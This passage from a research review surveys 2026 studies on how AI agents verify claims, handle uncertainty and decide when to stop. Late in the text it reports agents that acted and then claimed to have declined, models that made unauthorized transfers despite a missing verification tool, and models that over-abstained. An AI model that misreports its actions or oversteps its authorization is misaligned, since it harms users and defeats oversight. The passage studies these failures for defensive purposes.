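A program can check some claims without relying on the model's confidence at all. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that does this in four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent's tools makes each call itself. It saves a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts returned.
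2. It signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot forge a receipt.
3. The model writes its answer and tags each claim as, for example, a direct report, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. It also names the receipt that supports the claim.
4. A checker compares the claim with the receipt. A direct report must match the recorded facts, and "nothing found" needs a receipt that shows zero results. If the claim is an inference, its premises must appear in the receipt.

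In the earlier example of "no fraud reports about this supplier", the checker can tell whether the agent searched the database and found nothing or never searched it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 written scenarios in four languages and inserted an error into 1,200 of them:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
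| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checker raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean scenarios. The best alternative, a trained classifier, caught 68% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%, and the two figures should match because there were equal numbers of each type of error.

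False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the test. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 answers contained an error, the checker would catch about 17 and flag about 39 correct answers.

A valid receipt also doesn't show that the tool's output was correct. In state (c), the agent could have a valid receipt for reading an email that contains a fraudster's account number. "Matches the tool's output" would therefore be a safer label than "verified". The system also depends on the model to supply accurate tags. Models supplied tags only 85% to 92% of the time, and a model could tag an inference as a direct report. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

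### When the tool is another model

Some tools are language models, and their output is a poor basis for the label "verified". In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call it "semantic laundering" when a weakly supported claim gains a strong status merely by passing through an interface the system trusts.

They define a claim's support as the observations behind it and the valid rules that lead from them to the claim. A processing step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule whose correctness someone has established, such as a mathematical derivation. They sort tools into three types on this basis. An observer, such as a database query or a sensor, provides observations of the world. A computation, such as a sum, transforms existing observations. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which don't count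 as observations.

Common agent frameworks record the output of all three kinds of tool in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent guesses that the new account is genuine and calls a "risk expert" tool, a second language model that reads the same notice. The second model agrees, and the framework records its agreement as an observation. The guess now appears to have evidence behind it, although nobody has contacted the supplier. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a framework cannot rule out such circular support if it treats every tool result as an observation and lets model output affect a claim's status. A better second model wouldn't help. They propose labeling generators as such and keeping their output out of the observations.

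The argument is conceptual and rests on no experiments. It goes too far as a claim about probability. If two models are each right 80% of the time about whether an account is genuine, and their mistakes are independent, then their agreement raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second model always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 0.80. Two models that read the same forged notice are probably closer to the second case. An agent can reasonably record another model's view as an opinion, but not as a check.

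### Many records, one source

Several agents that share a memory can create the same false impression of support by repeating each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested rules for deciding which claims such a memory should accept. In the main test, six agents worked for six rounds. They read their own sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims, and a rule decided whether to store each one. Another copy of the model then answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so they knew which sources had copied which.

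They ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across models. Its last column covers only scenarios that contain a true answer.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Final answer false | Final answer true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
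| Majority of cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model judges | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Official source, no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The rule requiring two independent sources rejected a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. A true claim with only one source fails that test, however good the source is. The rule requiring an official source did best overall, but agents using it never got the right answer in the scenarios where they had to combine a background fact with later information.

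Both rules had a weakness that showed up when the researchers supplied a false claim and a copy of it. The figures are the share of runs in which the final answer repeated the false claim:

| Rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy marked as official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Official source, no contradiction | 0% | 0% | 70% |
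| Two independent sources, with every copy known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The program that looked for copies compared wording, so it often missed paraphrases. The official-source rule relied on a label that could be wrong. The last row uses the researchers' own record of who copied whom, which a real system would not have. Even that record does not show which claims are true, so the rule rejected copied claims whether they were true or false. When a second source had restated a claim independently, the rule accepted false claims in 95% of runs and true claims in 90%.

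Once a false claim was in memory with nothing to contradict it, the models repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. When a true claim that contradicted it was also stored, they gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 46. This is a good reason to keep both records of a disputed claim, as in state (d), instead of deleting the one that looks weaker, though all the evidence comes from one type of scenario.

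Repetition itself added few false claims. When the researchers stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims stored over 60 scenarios fell only from 28 to 27. Under the rule that accepted everything, the agents were mostly repeating falsehoods that their sources had already supplied. Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra agreement from repetition causes errors under rules that count supporters.

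### Correcting what depended on a false claim

Several of the same researchers had earlier built *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a memory designed to limit the damage from a wrong record. It borrows the database idea of a transaction, in which a change stays provisional until it passes a set of checks. A new claim starts as tentative. MemTX accepts it only if it has enough evidence, is still current, passes a comparison with conflicting records and does not rest on a withdrawn claim. If two equally authoritative sources conflict, MemTX sets the new claim aside for the user to review. It also blocks irreversible actions while some tentative claims are waiting for a decision.

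If an accepted claim later proves false, MemTX withdraws the beliefs that depended on it, as Doyle's program does. It also sets aside affected summaries until it can rebuild them, and logs any irreversible actions.

The researchers wrote 90 test cases. Sixty were traps, and the other 30 were legitimate tasks, included so that a system could not do well by blocking everything. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives on five models. MemTX did best on four and roughly tied with the best alternative on the fifth and strongest, GPT-5.5. It was also the only system that allowed no harm on any model. This is a strong result, but the researchers designed the cases around the kinds of failure MemTX is meant to prevent.

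In its strictest mode, MemTX requires at least one fully checked belief in memory before an irreversible action, but it does not require the action's own premises to be checked. By that condition alone, a verified postal address could allow a payment to an unverified account. MemTX also cannot repair connections that no one recorded. In the team's later benchmark, the Qwen agents never declared that a claim depended on something they had read in the shared memory, so a repair system that relied on their declarations would have had nothing to trace.

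He and Yu's program checks statements when the agent makes them. They tested it on 24 cases, including expired permissions, withdrawn sources and several records with a single origin. The program let through all five legitimate statements, and it let through none of the 19 unsafe ones without a qualification. A simpler rule that looked only at a source tag let through 18 of the 19. The comparison supports storing more than a source's name, since the tag did not show whether the source was current or independent. But He and Yu had already put the claims into structured form, and the test did not involve a language model. Five legitimate cases are also too few to estimate how often the program would block legitimate statements.

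### Storing labels as data

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that summaries and memory steps often drop "unverified" labels, which changes what later systems approve. The usual proposal is to store a claim's status as structured data instead of as text. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) points out that most memory systems store plain text, so a model that reads a record later has to infer the claim's source and type.

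*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested a modest version of this proposal. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. One form put the doubt in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified", and the other put the same doubt in brackets within the sentence. A language model then compressed each claim along with other notes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. A repeat of the Haiku test, with the prediction fixed in advance, gave almost the same difference. Making the bracketed note longer did not help.

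When Haiku had to fit eight notes into 25 words, the outcomes were:

| What happened to the claim | Labelled field | Brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept with its doubt | 44% | 21% |
| Kept as plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| Dropped | 45% | 52% |

The middle row matters most for safety, because an agent that remembers the new account but not the doubt may pay it, whereas one that forgets the account will probably have to ask for it again. The labelled form helped least with claims on which sources disagreed, and with Sonnet it made almost no difference to them. There were only seven such claims, but they resemble state (d). A separate record for each source might work better than one field describing the whole dispute.

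Kwon's fields were still text that a model could rewrite. A builder can avoid that loss by keeping the label in a database, where the summarizing model cannot change it. But ordinary software can also lose the label. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a program that merged similar notes copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the number of cases that supported each note. An early version of the support count also counted a case twice if the model listed it twice. The paper reports that the team now tests automatically whether support survives a merge.

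Reliable storage also preserves mistakes. If an employee wrongly marks the new account as verified, every later program will receive that label unchanged. These programs may also give the label more weight than they would give a sentence such as "the supplier seems to have confirmed this", which is another reason to store the check along with the label.

Marking too many claims as doubtful also causes problems. On a separate set of fixed cases in the shared-memory benchmark, Claude Opus 5 wrongly accepted claims less often than the smaller models (8% against 23% to 29%). But its overall accuracy was the lowest, at 41%, because it kept more than half of all claims out of the shared memory. In state (a), a company that held every notice until someone had checked it would delay 24 genuine changes of account for each forgery it stopped.

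## Do language models act on the uncertainty they report?

An accurate label or a calibrated number helps only if the agent uses it when choosing what to do. In some experiments, language models report sensible doubts and then act as if they had none. In others, they act largely in line with the doubts they report, but they report too little doubt. These faults need different fixes, and recording uncertainty in more detail would not help an agent that ignores it.

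### Forecasts that nobody can make

In the best-known fault of the first kind, a model answers a question it could recognize as unanswerable. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) had twelve models play an analyst whose client asks whether an asset's price will be higher in ten trading days. The direction of a price over such a short period is close to a coin toss. The model could give a probability, search the web for information up to the day of the question, or decline because nobody can predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted declining as the right choice in all 40 cases.

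| What the model saw | Share of decisions that gave a forecast |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models could read the panels. A related test used questions that could be answered from a panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models never declined to answer these, and 99.9% of their answers were right.

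Aggarwal calls giving a forecast "commitment" and argues that commitment rose without a matching change in belief. As the evidence grew, the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to forecast. The 4.7 comes from about 31 answers and the 7.7 from more than 250, and nobody knows what probabilities the models that declined would have given. Most of the forecasts were also close to 50%, which conveys little more than declining would. With the full panel, only 7.5% of all decisions included a probability at least 15 points away from 50%.

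In another of Aggarwal's tests, seven models also reported how much of a predictive edge they thought they had, and many did so even when they declined:

| Indicators shown | Share of decisions that gave a forecast | Average reported edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 9.2 |
| 7 | 50.0% | 14.1 |

By this measure, the models seem to have become somewhat more confident for no good reason, as well as readier to act.

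The forecasts were no use to the client. Their average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from answering "50%" every time. When the models put the probability of a price rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. That may partly be due to chance in the period studied, because the models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with each other 90% of the time, so they were often wrong together.

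Models differed widely in how often they gave a forecast. On a further set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, GPT-5.4 always gave a forecast with the full panel, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. But on a different set of market questions, Haiku gave a forecast 46% of the time and Opus 12.5%. A builder who compared Opus and Haiku on only one of these sets would choose the wrong model for the other.

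### Real and invented panels

To find out whether the models were responding to the information in the panel or to its appearance, Aggarwal replaced the numbers. There were 24 market events, and the same twelve models saw four versions of each:

| Panel | Share of decisions that gave a forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Short, with prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full, all numbers real | 37.6% |
| Full, six indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
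| Full, every number taken from another date | 36.8% |

The invented panels were as effective as the real one at prompting forecasts. Aggarwal concludes that authoritative presentation leads models to forecast, whatever the data are. But the models could not detect the substitution, and a careful person would also treat an undetectable forgery as real. The difference between the short and full panels is better evidence of a fault, because the full panel's extra indicators raised the share of forecasts by 13 points without making the question any easier to answer.

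Nearly all of that increase came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rose from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the full one. Three other models almost always gave a forecast, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced output that the program couldn't read.

The models did reject a panel that belonged to the wrong asset, so they checked whether the evidence was relevant. That check isn't enough for a purchasing agent, because a fraudster can easily add the right supplier name, reference number and tax code to a forged notice. None of these details makes the new account more likely to be genuine.

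### Asking for the category first

Aggarwal then told the models to classify the question's knowability before acting. With the full panel, they called it irreducible 90% of the time, meaning that nothing available now could settle it. Across trials with the full panel and with the bare question, they gave a forecast in only 4 of the 910 cases they called irreducible (0.4%). The share of full-panel trials that ended in a forecast fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, so the content of the instruction mattered.

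The models usually forecast when they had not labelled a case "irreducible", and rarely did when they had. With the full panel, they gave a forecast in 10.2% of cases, and forecasts that came after "irreducible" account for less than one percentage point of that. The rest must come from the remaining tenth of cases, so the models gave a forecast in roughly nine out of ten of those.

This experiment was not a fair test of whether a category guides action better than a number does, although its results seem to point that way. In the standard prompt, the model wrote its probability after its decision, so the number could not have guided the decision unless the model had already worked it out in hidden reasoning. The category came before the decision. Aggarwal also found in pilot runs that the effect shrank when the prompt explained that 50 means a coin flip, which suggests that a number can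 keep a model from acting if the model knows what the number means.

A program can also use the number. In a separate test of six open models, the best cut-off on the reported edge separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 83.7% accuracy. The models' own choices were right 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% if web searches are left out. Aggarwal chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so it would probably do a little worse on new questions.

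Another explanation is that models keep their answers consistent with what they have just written. The option to decline described the outcome as "genuinely unpredictable", which is almost the definition of "irreducible", so a model that had just called a question irreducible could hardly give a forecast without contradicting itself.

A researcher could test this by supplying the label from outside and sometimes making it wrong. A model that uses the category to reason about the question should notice some of the wrong labels, whereas one that only keeps its choice consistent with the label should follow them all. The researcher could also have the model state its probability before choosing, with a decline option that doesn't repeat the wording of the category. Until someone runs such tests, the result supports having an agent write down its assessment before it chooses, but not one form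 of assessment over another. If consistency is the cause, an agent that has wrongly labelled the new bank account "verified" will probably follow that label as closely as it would a correct one.

### Training a model to hold back

Training can also produce this restraint. Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases whose panel answered the question, so that the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

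On the original 40 market cases, the trained model never gave a forecast, whatever it was shown. With so few cases, its true forecasting rate could still be as high as about 9%. When it was shown two prices, it asked for a web search instead of declining in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could reveal a future price.

Aggarwal tested the model on questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. The model declined none of them, so it had not simply learned to decline questions about the future. It did decline every question about a hidden present fact, such as the result of a die that someone has already rolled and covered.

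The model no longer reliably declined unanswerable questions when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. One measure of this is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the share of answerable ones it declines. In the main training run, this score fell from 100 to 54 points on cryptocurrency, from 100 to 4 on sport and from 83 to −8 on weather. The model mostly asked for useless searches instead of giving forecasts. A variant trained on 516 cases did worse. In one of its four runs, it gave a forecast on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 points away from 50%.

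Aggarwal argues that the restraint holds only if the format leaves the model room to reason. Consistent with this, the short format also cut accuracy on answerable questions from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. But in the prompt for the 40 market cases, where restraint was perfect, the model wrote its one sentence of reasoning after its decision, so that sentence cannot have shaped the decision. The short format may have failed for another reason, such as being unlike the formats in the training data.

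The limit on how long a model can reason seems to matter in other systems. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning meant to make agents act on what they believe. An agent trained with one variant sometimes ended a task without answering. In those tasks, its reasoning hit a length limit in 91% of the turns where it already had enough evidence, and it then took another step instead of answering.

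Training the 3-billion-parameter model to decline also made its stated probabilities less reliable, which would make it harder for a builder to apply a cost threshold to them. Its training answers contained only two probabilities, 90 for yes and 10 for no. With the short format, the model stated an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions but was right 57% of the time.

### Thresholds when nobody states the costs

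Aggarwal's models were not told how serious a bad forecast would be, so their caution depended on their own defaults. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how much those defaults differ between models. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, which gave the model a probability to use. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

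A line fitted to each model's escalation rates gives the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which means their fitted escalation rates stay above one half even for a rule that is always right.

With these thresholds, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it were 12.5 times as bad. Neither ratio is wrong, since the prompt didn't say how bad each outcome was, but both would be too low for the invoice, where an error costs 20 times as much as an escalation. A model's size and developer didn't predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

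The researchers also estimated how accurate each model believes itself to be from how often the model escalated once the statistical rule was removed. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Because the method infers a model's beliefs from its actions, it cannot show whether the model's actions match its beliefs.

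The more direct test is what happened when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating. The right threshold is then 75%. The table gives the share of decisions on the correct side of it:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
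| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs, to have a basis for choosing a threshold, and reasoning, to work out what those costs implied. GPT-5-mini improved with either one alone, possibly because it always does some reasoning. Even with both, it chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the prompt contained every number it needed.

Fine-tuning nearly removed those errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every set of tasks, including film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually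 between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

So a small model can learn to act on a probability almost perfectly, but that doesn't teach it to work out the probability. A program could have done the arithmetic without any training.

### Announced payoffs

In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had to supply the probability themselves. I-CALM is a prompt that instructs a model to answer a factual question or say "I don't know", and to report its confidence. It also lists principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and states the payoff for each result. In the main test, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer when 2p − 1 is at least 0.4,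 or p is at least 0.7.

The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, show how closely the model followed that rule. The last column is calculated from the announced payoffs and the reported results.

| Method | Share answered | Wrong among answered | Points per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | −5 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 45 |
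| Program ranks answers by stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 34 |
| Decline every question | 0% | None | 40 |

With I-CALM, the model did far better than with a plain question but worse than if it had declined every question. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% at which answering becomes better than declining. Overconfidence could explain this even if the model applied the threshold faithfully, because its stated confidence in those answers was off by about 15 points on average.

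The program did slightly better than I-CALM when it used the same model's numbers and had to answer as many questions. For that model, the numbers were more useful when software applied them. I-CALM beat the program on the two other models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. The vague instruction to say "I don't know" scored best on GPT-5 mini but made Llama abstain on 99.8% of questions, so a builder can't rely on it across models.

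### "Insufficient evidence" as an answer of its own

A confidence cut-off uses the model's uncertainty to make a decision after the model has picked an answer. The alternative is to train the model with "insufficient evidence" as one of its possible answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small text classifier this way. It outputs probabilities for "yes", "no" and "TBD", which covers cases where the evidence supports neither.

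Suppose a note on the invoice reads, "The supplier confirmed the account, but the portal lists another one." A classifier trained only on yes and no might give "yes" a probability of 0.97 because of the word "confirmed", and a cut-off of 0.95 would let the payment through. A model trained on contradictory notes can classify this note as needing review. Chandrasekaran added training examples of contradiction, negation and hedged wording for this reason.

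The classifier was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. Its F1 score, which falls both when the classifier misuses a label and when it fails to use it, was 0.80 for "TBD", 0.83 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no", so it learned "TBD" almost as well as the other two labels. Testing whether the "TBD" label leads to better decisions than a cut-off would require having both methods refer the same share of cases and comparing the harm from the remaining errors.

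The two methods can also be used together. The operator can require a probability of at least 0.95 for "yes", send everything else to review, and change that threshold without retraining. But a single "TBD" label would not distinguish state (c) from state (d).

### Choices that follow inflated estimates

There is good evidence that some models act on the probabilities they state. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Before each choice, the model could see the results of the contracts it had already accepted, and it stated its chance of success. The researchers selected the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every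 contract and $4.50 by accepting only those it would complete.

All the models overestimated their chances, and still estimated their success rate at more than 50% after a run in which they had failed half the time. Their choices roughly maximized expected utility given those estimates. This suggests builders should correct the estimates first, since the models would then choose better without further help.

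The test of rationality is fairly lenient. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same choices they were trying to explain. With only $1 to win or lose, this is close to giving each model its own probability threshold and checking that it accepts the contracts above it. A model that needed an 80% chance of winning to accept an even bet would pass the test, because it would be treated as very averse to risk.

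By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half, the right number, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues read this as strong risk aversion, but the model may also have learned from its failures while its stated estimate lagged behind. Aggarwal's models showed a similar gap between what they stated and how they acted, but in Sonnet's case the action was the better guide.

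The two studies may disagree because their prompts differed. Barkan and colleagues stated the payoffs and asked for a probability along with each decision. Aggarwal's standard prompt included no payoffs, and the model gave its probability after deciding. Qwen's results with and without stated costs are consistent with this explanation. Models may act on their uncertainty mainly when they are told the costs and asked for a probability as they decide. None of these experiments changed only the order of the questions, so this is still a guess.

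All these models are also older than the current ones. In one recent test of whether models act on facts they know, described next, the newest models no longer made an error that was common among older ones.

### When the agent has nothing to doubt

An agent that acts on its uncertainty can still fail if its tools leave out information that should make it uncertain. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an archive for records from a given year. The archive held 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returned at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". This output gives an agent no reason to lower its probability, widen an interval or mark the total as unverified. A checker that compares the agent's answer with the tool's output will approve the answer.

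When the researchers reworded the output to state its scope and completeness, unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by 62 to 92 percentage points. The new wording also included instructions on how to behave, so the disclosure may account for only part of the drop. Agents still used document numbers as if they were scan numbers, even when a label named the numbering system.

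Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied the results of a search and recorded whether the agent then took an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two people have that name. The table shows the share of runs in which agents acted without asking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

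| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

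The second row matches the first because an agent that sees exactly the same thing whether one record exists or two must act equally often in both cases until it asks someone. Zhao and colleagues proved this for any agent, however it represents uncertainty. The agent can be safer with two records only if it also asks more often when there is one.

The row with the count shows a different failure, because the agent had the fact it needed. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked separately, but most of the agents that could do so still acted on the record in view in at least a quarter of runs. Agents rarely acted after opening the second record, while about three-quarters of the runs in which they didn't open it ended in an action. More reasoning helped one of the earlier agents, gpt-oss-120b, a good deal. It opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and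 in over 90% at high effort, after which it acted in under 5%. The newest models always opened the second record and never acted.

A limit stated in the tool's description often failed to stop the newest models, but a note in the tool's result nearly always stopped them. The note also stopped them when there was only one Sophia Silva, so the user had to answer a needless question. A tool that returns the number of matches with each result avoids both problems, because the agent can see whether it needs to ask.

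## Which kind of ignorance calls for asking, checking or declining?

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation, and the agent finds two passengers with that name. It can ask the user which one they meant. If it had recorded only a 50% chance of having the right reservation, that number would show that cancelling was risky but not what to do instead.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 that its intended payment is right. The losses are 20 for a wrong payment, 5 for declining and 1 for any question or check, so paying has an expected loss of 6. If the agent consults a source that has the answer, it can then do the right thing with no further loss. If it consults any other source, it learns nothing and declines, for a total loss of 6.

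| Cause of the doubt | Ask the user | Check a record | Ask the manager | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user didn't say which of two invoices to pay | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Nobody has checked the account number | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Two company rules conflict | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| The right choice depends on tomorrow's exchange rate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An agent that stores only the 0.7 would decline all four times. If it also stores the cause, it can cut the loss to 1 in the first three cases and avoid a useless question in the fourth.

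Diagnosing the cause can help even if the agent often gets it wrong. If the agent picks the right source with probability d, asking once and declining if that fails has an expected loss of 6 − 5d. When d is above 0.2, this is less than the loss from declining immediately. If a question adds a loss of 4 instead of 1, d must be above 0.8.

### Eight reasons to stop

The best evidence on how agents handle different causes comes from AgentAbstain, in which Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ only by one change to the request, the data or the tools. The agent should complete one task and openly refuse or ask a question in the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability a gets both right with probability a(1 − a),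 which is at most 25%.

Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Newer models may well do better, since the newest ones in the reservation test always stopped when they could see both records.

The table gives the scores by cause. The averages are calculated from the published scores of the 17 models.

| Cause | What is wrong | Average | Best model |
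| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting evidence | Sources disagree | 28% | 40% |
| Conflicting constraints | The agent cannot meet all the conditions | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes | A mistake would do disproportionate harm | 36% | 53% |
| Ambiguous action | The request has more than one reading | 39% | 53% |
| Missing parameter | The request lacks a necessary detail | 51% | 69% |
| Emergent risk | The agent discovers a danger along the way | 55% | 74% |
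| Tool failure | A necessary tool stops working | 56% | 76% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no tool for the job | 67% | 97% |

Agents did worst when sources disagreed, as in state (d). They usually noticed when they lacked a tool, perhaps because they could not continue without it, but an agent with two conflicting records can pick one and continue. Tool failure, conflicting evidence and emergent risk appear only once the agent starts using its tools. In 74% of the failures to stop in those three categories, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output.

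AgentAbstain doesn't test whether agents choose the response that fits the cause of their ignorance, because it counts any explicit refusal or question as correct. An agent that refuses to book a flight because the user left out the date gets the same credit as one that asks for the date, though most users would much prefer the question.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to stop is largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Within each model, passing the version of a task that should be completed had a slightly negative correlation with passing the version that should be declined, averaging −0.10. This correlation is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a model that refuses both versions of a suspicious-looking task fails the first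 and passes the second, which lowers the correlation even if skill helps with both.

Later Claude and Gemini models were better than earlier ones mainly at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. So developers' training choices probably matter, and a builder can't assume that a more capable model will be better at stopping.

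In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have stopped, agents acted and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the runs that involved changing something. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account had too little money. In another 17.8% of runs, agents took no critical action but didn't make clear that they had declined. That does no immediate harm, but the user may think the task is finished.

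### Stopping the agent from outside

Luo, Wen and Wang studied the same problem at about the same time, in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues, Luo's team altered existing tests of web shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks were impossible, either because the request was faulty or because the environment lacked something the agent needed. They measured both whether agents stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent that gives up only after fifty searches has wasted time and money, even if it does no damage.

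Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a way to make agents stop by putting a program between the model and its tools. The program checks for required inputs, tries up to five times to confirm the state of the world, and uses a separate model to check whether the user has approved this particular action. If a condition fails, the program tells the agent which one. They compared an agent using this checkpoint with one with no such policy and one with only written instructions to be careful. In the table, the first figure is the share of unsafe actions blocked and the second is the share of authorized tasks completed.

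| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

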